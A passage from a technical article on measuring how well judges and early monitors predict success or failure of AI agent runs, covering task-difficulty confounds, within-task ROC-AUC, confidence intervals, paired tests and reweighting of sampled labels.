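If an agent succeeds at a task with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r independent runs is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

A task with a 10% success rate has an 18% chance of producing both a success and a failure in two runs, 34% in four and 65% in ten. At a 2% success rate, the chance is only 18% even with ten runs. A hard benchmark can therefore have thousands of runs and very few usable tasks. Tasks that the agent always fails drop out of the calculation, so the result doesn't measure how the judge handles them.

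The average can also hide differences between tasks. Bulut tested a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations after the first four tokens of its answer to a maths problem. The classifier's pooled ROC-AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem average was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. When Bulut fitted a separate classifier to each problem, three of the 22 had a clear signal, with ROC-AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first.

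### How much of a monitor's score is task difficulty

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks several times. One has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, of which about 17% succeeded. The researchers trained monitors on features such as message lengths, errors, repeated actions and the words in the run, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data:

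| Predictor | Pooled ROC-AUC | Within-task ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Task-rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and repository name | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After five turns, the monitor beats chance by 0.19 in the pooled score and by 0.04 within tasks. The gap narrows later in the run, which could be partly because short runs drop out. But within-task ROC-AUC also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

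In a second collection, 67,074 runs by a stronger coding model, the monitor's within-task ROC-AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while its pooled score was about 0.67. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval, the predictor that replaces the rest of a run with its own forecast, reached a pooled ROC-AUC of up to 0.72 on these tasks, but its within-task score was exactly 0.5. By the end of the run, its pooled score was up to 0.77 and its within-task score was still below 0.58.

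Failures may be harder to recognise when the agent is stronger. In a third collection, with 17 models, within-task ROC-AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These individual figures are uncertain because the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model. The overall trend is better supported, with a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the monitor's score.

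These results mostly concern monitors that see the beginning of a run, so they don't show that a judge reading a finished run would do as badly. Such a judge still needs its own within-task test, because its pooled score could also come from recognising which tasks are hard.

### Run length and step number

Long runs can predict failure partly because hard tasks take more steps, whether or not the agent succeeds. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every coding agent studied, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. The ROC-AUC of 0.716 that Naagarajan and Streif got from the number of steps alone may therefore partly reflect which tasks were hard.

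Length causes a further problem when a judge gives a score at every step. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compares a small agent's confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole run. Failed runs last longer, so late steps come mostly from failures, and a predictor that simply gives earlier steps higher scores does well. The remedy is to compare confidence only between runs of the same task at the same step:

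| Comparison, over all steps | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any two steps | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Same task | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Same task and same step | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Even within tasks, the step number scores higher than the agent's confidence when comparisons aren't matched by step. Matching them makes every comparison a tie for the step number, which lowers its score to 0.50. The agent's confidence still scores above chance, but by a smaller margin.

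The paper then trains the agent to state confidence that matches the eventual outcome. The most helpful training method raised pooled ROC-AUC over the first three steps from 0.69 to 0.79. Most of this gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail.

The within-task result is much less clear because only 20 of the 128 test tasks had mixed outcomes before training, and 15 did afterwards. The average within-task ROC-AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.66, but the two averages cover different sets of tasks because training changed which tasks had mixed outcomes. On the only seven tasks with mixed outcomes both times, the average fell by 0.09, with an interval from −0.26 to +0.06. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent succeeded in less than 2% of runs, only two or three tasks had mixed outcomes, too few for a meaningful estimate.

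Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, another text game. Within-task ROC-AUC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13) on tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training. The gain disappeared over the full run, and the results don't show whether it came from the confidence training or from the agent stating its confidence more consistently.

### Which model produced the run

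Many public collections have only one run per model on each task. A researcher can still compare a success with a failure on the same task, but the two runs come from different models. Shi and Assunção (2026) show in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a judge can do well on these comparisons by recognising the stronger model.

They used 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. The table covers the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20. Issue difficulty is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and model identity is the model's overall failure rate on other issues. The monitor is a classifier based on the words in the run so far, without the issue text or the model's name. The last two columns split the same-issue pairs by which model failed:

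| Predictor | Pooled | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Monitor | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The monitor's same-issue score is 0.610, but predicting from the model's name alone scores 0.724, so the monitor's score is weak evidence that it recognises bad runs. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the monitor ranked the two runs in the wrong order more than half the time. A judge that recognised bad runs should score above 0.5 in both of the last columns.

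Shi and Assunção also added the monitor's score to issue difficulty and model identity. In all 18 versions they tried, the effect on pooled ROC-AUC was statistically equivalent to zero, using a margin of 0.02 that they set in advance. The monitors were simple text classifiers and a small language model, so a more capable judge might still improve the predictions. Testing that properly would require several runs by each model on each issue.

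What to do after a failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção suggest stopping or asking a person if the issue is too hard, switching models if the model is too weak, and retrying if the model can solve the issue but this attempt went wrong. In the Django example, Task-rate would raise an alarm on all ten runs of the harder issue, where a retry works about one time in ten. It would miss the single failure on the easier issue, which a retry would probably fix.

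### When predicting the task is the aim

A judge that only recognises hard tasks is enough for choosing which tasks to give an agent. No runs exist when that choice is made, so a within-task score of 0.5 doesn't matter.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated the value of such predictions by replaying recorded runs of an agent on 500 coding tasks, with a budget of two million tokens. The agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in rotation. It solved 167 when they were ranked by another model's success rate and by average token use, close to the 173 solved under a policy given the agent's own success rates. The figures for average token use came from the agent's complete records, which a user starting on new tasks wouldn't have.

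Stopping runs early was much less useful. In a replay with another agent and 250 tasks, a policy that only stopped runs early solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by expected success and cost. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy brought no measurable gain. To help there, a monitor would need an estimated within-task ROC-AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

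In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict success on coding tasks that no agent has attempted. Their model estimates each task's difficulty from its description, code repository, tests and reference solution, then combines that estimate with the agent's known ability. Its ROC-AUC was 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified tasks left out of training. They propose using the model to design benchmarks, test new agents on fewer tasks and choose tasks for training. Deciding which tasks to delegate would need the same kind of prediction, but they didn't test that use.

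The baseline for this score is 0.718, which a predictor achieved knowing only each agent's average success rate and nothing about the tasks. It is above 0.5 because the test included both strong and weak agents. Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect across their 17 benchmarks, where giving every task the same difficulty produced a ROC-AUC of 0.715. They recommend checking instead how often a predictor puts two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order of difficulty. Someone choosing tasks for one agent can also calculate ROC-AUC across tasks for that agent alone, where the baseline is 0.5.

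The 0.841 figure is probably too optimistic for delegation, because a task that still needs doing has no reference solution. Ge and colleagues got 0.786 with only the problem description. Predictions also get worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. When they trained on three other benchmarks and tested on SWE-bench Pro, their best ROC-AUC was 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571.

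## Collect enough successes, and show the uncertainty

Informative's recall of 75% rests on 20 runs, not 200, because only successful runs count towards recall. On another 20 successes, the same judge might find 12 or 18. A confidence interval shows how much the score could vary by chance. For a share such as recall, the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well even with few cases. If a judge finds a share r of n successes, the 95% interval is

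[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Informative, the intervals are:

| Score | Counts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 15/20 = 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Precision | 15/35 = 43% | 28% to 59% |
| Specificity | 160/180 = 89% | 83% to 93% |

Another 1,800 failed runs would narrow the interval for specificity to about 1.4 points on either side, but the interval for recall would stay the same.

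*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler interval for tests with many questions, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). This interval is unreliable with few cases. If a judge found all 20 successes, it would run from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%.

### How many successes are enough

To estimate recall to within w either side, a researcher needs roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ w²

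successes. For a recall of 75% and a margin of ten points, that is 72. Finding 54 of 72 gives an interval of 64% to 84%. At a success rate of 10%, collecting 72 successes takes about 720 runs, and at 2% it takes about 3,600. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many.

A single model rarely provides that many successes on a hard benchmark. GLM-5.3 solved 12 of the 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. If a judge recognised nine of those 12 successes, the interval for its recall would be 47% to 91%.

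A high kappa can be based on just as few cases. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compares a GPT-4.1-mini judge with human labels on 50 answers from web agents. The judge agreed with people on 96% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83, far better than always answering "incorrect", which would give 86% agreement and a kappa of zero. But people had marked only seven answers correct. The judge labelled six of those correct, so the interval for its recall is 49% to 97%. If it had missed one more, kappa would have been 0.73.

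### Sets with no successes

If none of the 200 runs had succeeded, recall and ROC-AUC would be undefined, and no score could distinguish All-fail from a perfect judge.

Even if n independent runs produce no successes, a researcher can still put a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ n on the success rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 200 runs, the limit is 1.5%. If the true rate were 1%, a researcher would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

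Collecting successes usually takes less effort with a stronger agent or easier tasks. Recall measured on those successes may not apply to the original agent, since Li found that judges treat the work of strong and weak agents differently. It would still reveal a judge that never predicts success.

### Intervals for kappa and F1

Wilson's formula doesn't work for kappa or F1, because neither is a simple share of a fixed number of runs. The bootstrap works for almost any score:

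1. Draw 200 runs at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

If the runs are independent, Informative's interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.65 for kappa and 0.4 to 0.7 for F1. On the Landis and Koch scale for kappa, its agreement with the labels could range from "fair" to "substantial".

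Some bootstrap draws may contain no successes. With 20 successes in 200 runs this almost never happens, but with two successes it happens in 13% of draws. When Li tested corrections carried over from one agent version to the next, 24.6% of the bootstrap ratios were undefined. Researchers should report how often this happens, because silently dropping those draws can make the interval look more reliable than it is.

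The bootstrap also fails when a judge scores exactly 0% or 100%, since every resample then gives the same result. *trajectory-judge* uses exact intervals in those cases. With no false alarms on 100 clean runs, the exact interval is 0% to 3.6%.

### Resample whole tasks

Attempts at the same task are not independent. In the previous section's example, the 200 runs were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, with nine successes on each of two tasks and one on each of two others. Two tasks therefore produced 18 of the 20 successes. A judge that labels one correct solution to a task a success will probably do the same for the others, so its recall depends mostly on its predictions for those two tasks.

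The solution is to draw whole tasks in step 1, with all of their runs. In this example, 12% of draws would contain neither of the two main tasks, so the interval for recall would be much wider. Even that interval is rough, because four tasks with successes are too few to show how much tasks differ. A researcher should therefore report both the number of successes and the number of tasks they came from.

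*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples whole tasks, including when it compares how often verifiers pass failed runs. For monitors that score every step, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples whole runs, because steps in the same run are related.

The design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses for comparisons between models, gives a quick estimate of how much this matters:

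design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation between runs of the same task

The correlation is between the judge's results, such as right or wrong, on different runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 200 runs carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval for accuracy is almost twice as wide as it would be if all 200 were independent.

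The effect varies considerably between tests. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

### Compare two judges on the same runs

Two judges' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the judges is clear. Informative found 15 of the 20 successes and Strict found 8, which gives intervals of 53% to 89% and 22% to 61%. If Informative's 15 included all eight that Strict found, the judges would disagree on seven successes, and Informative would be right about all seven. If the judges were equally good at finding successes, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all seven favouring the same judge would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%.

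This is McNemar's test, which ignores the runs that both judges get right or both get wrong. If only the first judge is right on b runs and only the second on c runs, the exact version is

P = 2 × the chance of at most min(b, c) heads in b + c coin tosses, capped at 1

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact version because the common approximation needs about 25 disagreements.

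Accuracy can hide a difference that the test shows in recall. Suppose that Strict's three false successes are also among Informative's 20. Then there are 17 failures that only Strict judges correctly, and seven successes that only Informative does. Strict's accuracy is five percentage points higher, but P is 0.064, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The judges still clearly differ on both classes, but Strict is better on failures and Informative on successes, so the differences partly cancel out in accuracy.

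The exact paired test needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level, even if they all favour the same judge. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares how often audio models and people noticed faults, using at most eight clips per comparison. Separate intervals for the models and the people suggested a difference in seven of 48 comparisons. Only two of the seven passed the test, and in both, one side noticed all eight faults and the other noticed none. The paper treats the other five as inconclusive because they had too few clips, which is safer than concluding that there was no difference.

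To compare two judges on kappa, F1 or ROC-AUC, a researcher can calculate both judges' scores on each bootstrap draw and record the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *trajectory-judge* uses the same draws for all five of its judges so that they can be compared this way.

McNemar's test also assumes that runs are independent. Subramanian avoids this problem with a test that randomly flips the sign of the difference between two judges for all of a prompt's runs together, and also adjusts for the number of comparisons. A judge that can abstain may skip the hardest runs, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two judges only on items that both scored.

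### Choose which runs to label

When successes are rare, a random sample spends most of the labelling effort on failures. There are two ways to use a limited budget better:

- **Sample by label.** If an automatic check has already labelled every run but the judge is expensive, test the judge on all the successes and some of the failures.
- **Sample by verdict.** If the judge is cheap but labels are expensive, run the judge on everything, then label all its success verdicts and some of its failure verdicts.

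Both change the mix of runs, and some scores change with it. The table shows what Informative would score if the sampled runs were perfectly representative of their groups:

| | All 200 runs | All successes, a quarter of failures | All success verdicts, a fifth of failure verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs used | 200 | 65 | 68 |
| Correct successes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| False successes | 20 | 5 | 20 |
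| Missed successes | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct failures | 160 | 40 | 32 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| Specificity | 89% | 89% | 62% |
| Precision | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Sampling by label preserves ROC-AUC, recall and specificity, and therefore balanced accuracy. Sampling by verdict preserves precision and the share of failure verdicts that are right. Accuracy, F1 and kappa need reweighting in both cases.

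Reweighting multiplies each count by the number of runs in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. In the last column, the researcher labelled 33 of the 165 failure verdicts, so each stands for five runs. The one missed success becomes 5 and the 32 correct failures become 160. The success verdicts have a weight of 1 because the researcher labelled all of them. The reweighted counts match the original ones, so every score returns to its value for the full 200 runs. FailBench used the same kind of calculation in its projection for RoboFAC-7B, starting from a sample balanced by label.

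Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate of recall is still uncertain because here it depends on a single missed success. If the 33 failure verdicts had included none, estimated recall would be 100%, and if they had included two, it would be 60%. With five missed successes among the 165, the chance of drawing none is 32%. Sampling by verdict therefore saves a lot of work when measuring precision, but measuring recall still requires labelling many failure verdicts.

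### A reweighted test in CUA-Universe

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, sampled by verdict to check a judge that selects training data for desktop agents. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task, a record of the agent's actions and up to 15 screenshots, then gives a score from 0 to 1. It accepts runs that score at least 0.75. For each of 16 applications, three annotators who couldn't see the scores labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs:

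| | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 accepted runs | 475 | 5 | 0 |
| 480 rejected runs | 25 | 406 | 49 |

Only a full success counts as a success here, so the judge's precision is 475/480, or 99.0%. The judge's actual acceptance rate ranged from 46% to 59% across the applications. Shi and colleagues use these rates to reweight the counts and report 97.0% agreement with people and a kappa of 0.94, compared with 96.9% and 0.94 for the unweighted counts. Reweighting makes little difference because the judge accepts about half of all runs, as in the sample.

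The judge's errors would matter much more on a hard benchmark. Suppose the judge accepted only 10% of runs, with its error rates among accepted and rejected runs unchanged. Agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be 0.78 and recall only 68%. Recall would be that low because rejected runs would be nine times as common as accepted ones, so the 5.2% of them that were actually successes (25 of 480 in the sample) would make up about a third of all successes. The paper calls this 5.2% the false-negative rate, a term that usually means the share of successes that a judge misses. That share is about 4.5% after reweighting to the actual mix of accepted and rejected runs.

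The judge also scores the project's benchmark, where one model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged only 0.189 out of 1. That model's runs probably include far fewer successes than the validation sample, so the judge's recall on those runs needs a separate check.

The evidence for clean training data is strong, though less exact than the paper implies. Shi and colleagues call 1.0% an upper bound on wrong labels among accepted runs, because all five errors were partial successes. But 1.0% is the sample rate, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.4%. At those rates, about 22 to 119 of the 4,923 runs accepted for training would fall short of full success. The sample contained no outright failures, so by the rule of three they could make up as much as 0.6% of accepted runs.

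The results for single applications are much less certain. Precision was 100% for 12 of the 16, but with only 30 accepted runs each, their Wilson intervals go down to 89%. Precision was lowest for Godot, a game engine, at 93%. Its interval is 79% to 98%, so the sample is too small to show that the judge is less reliable there.
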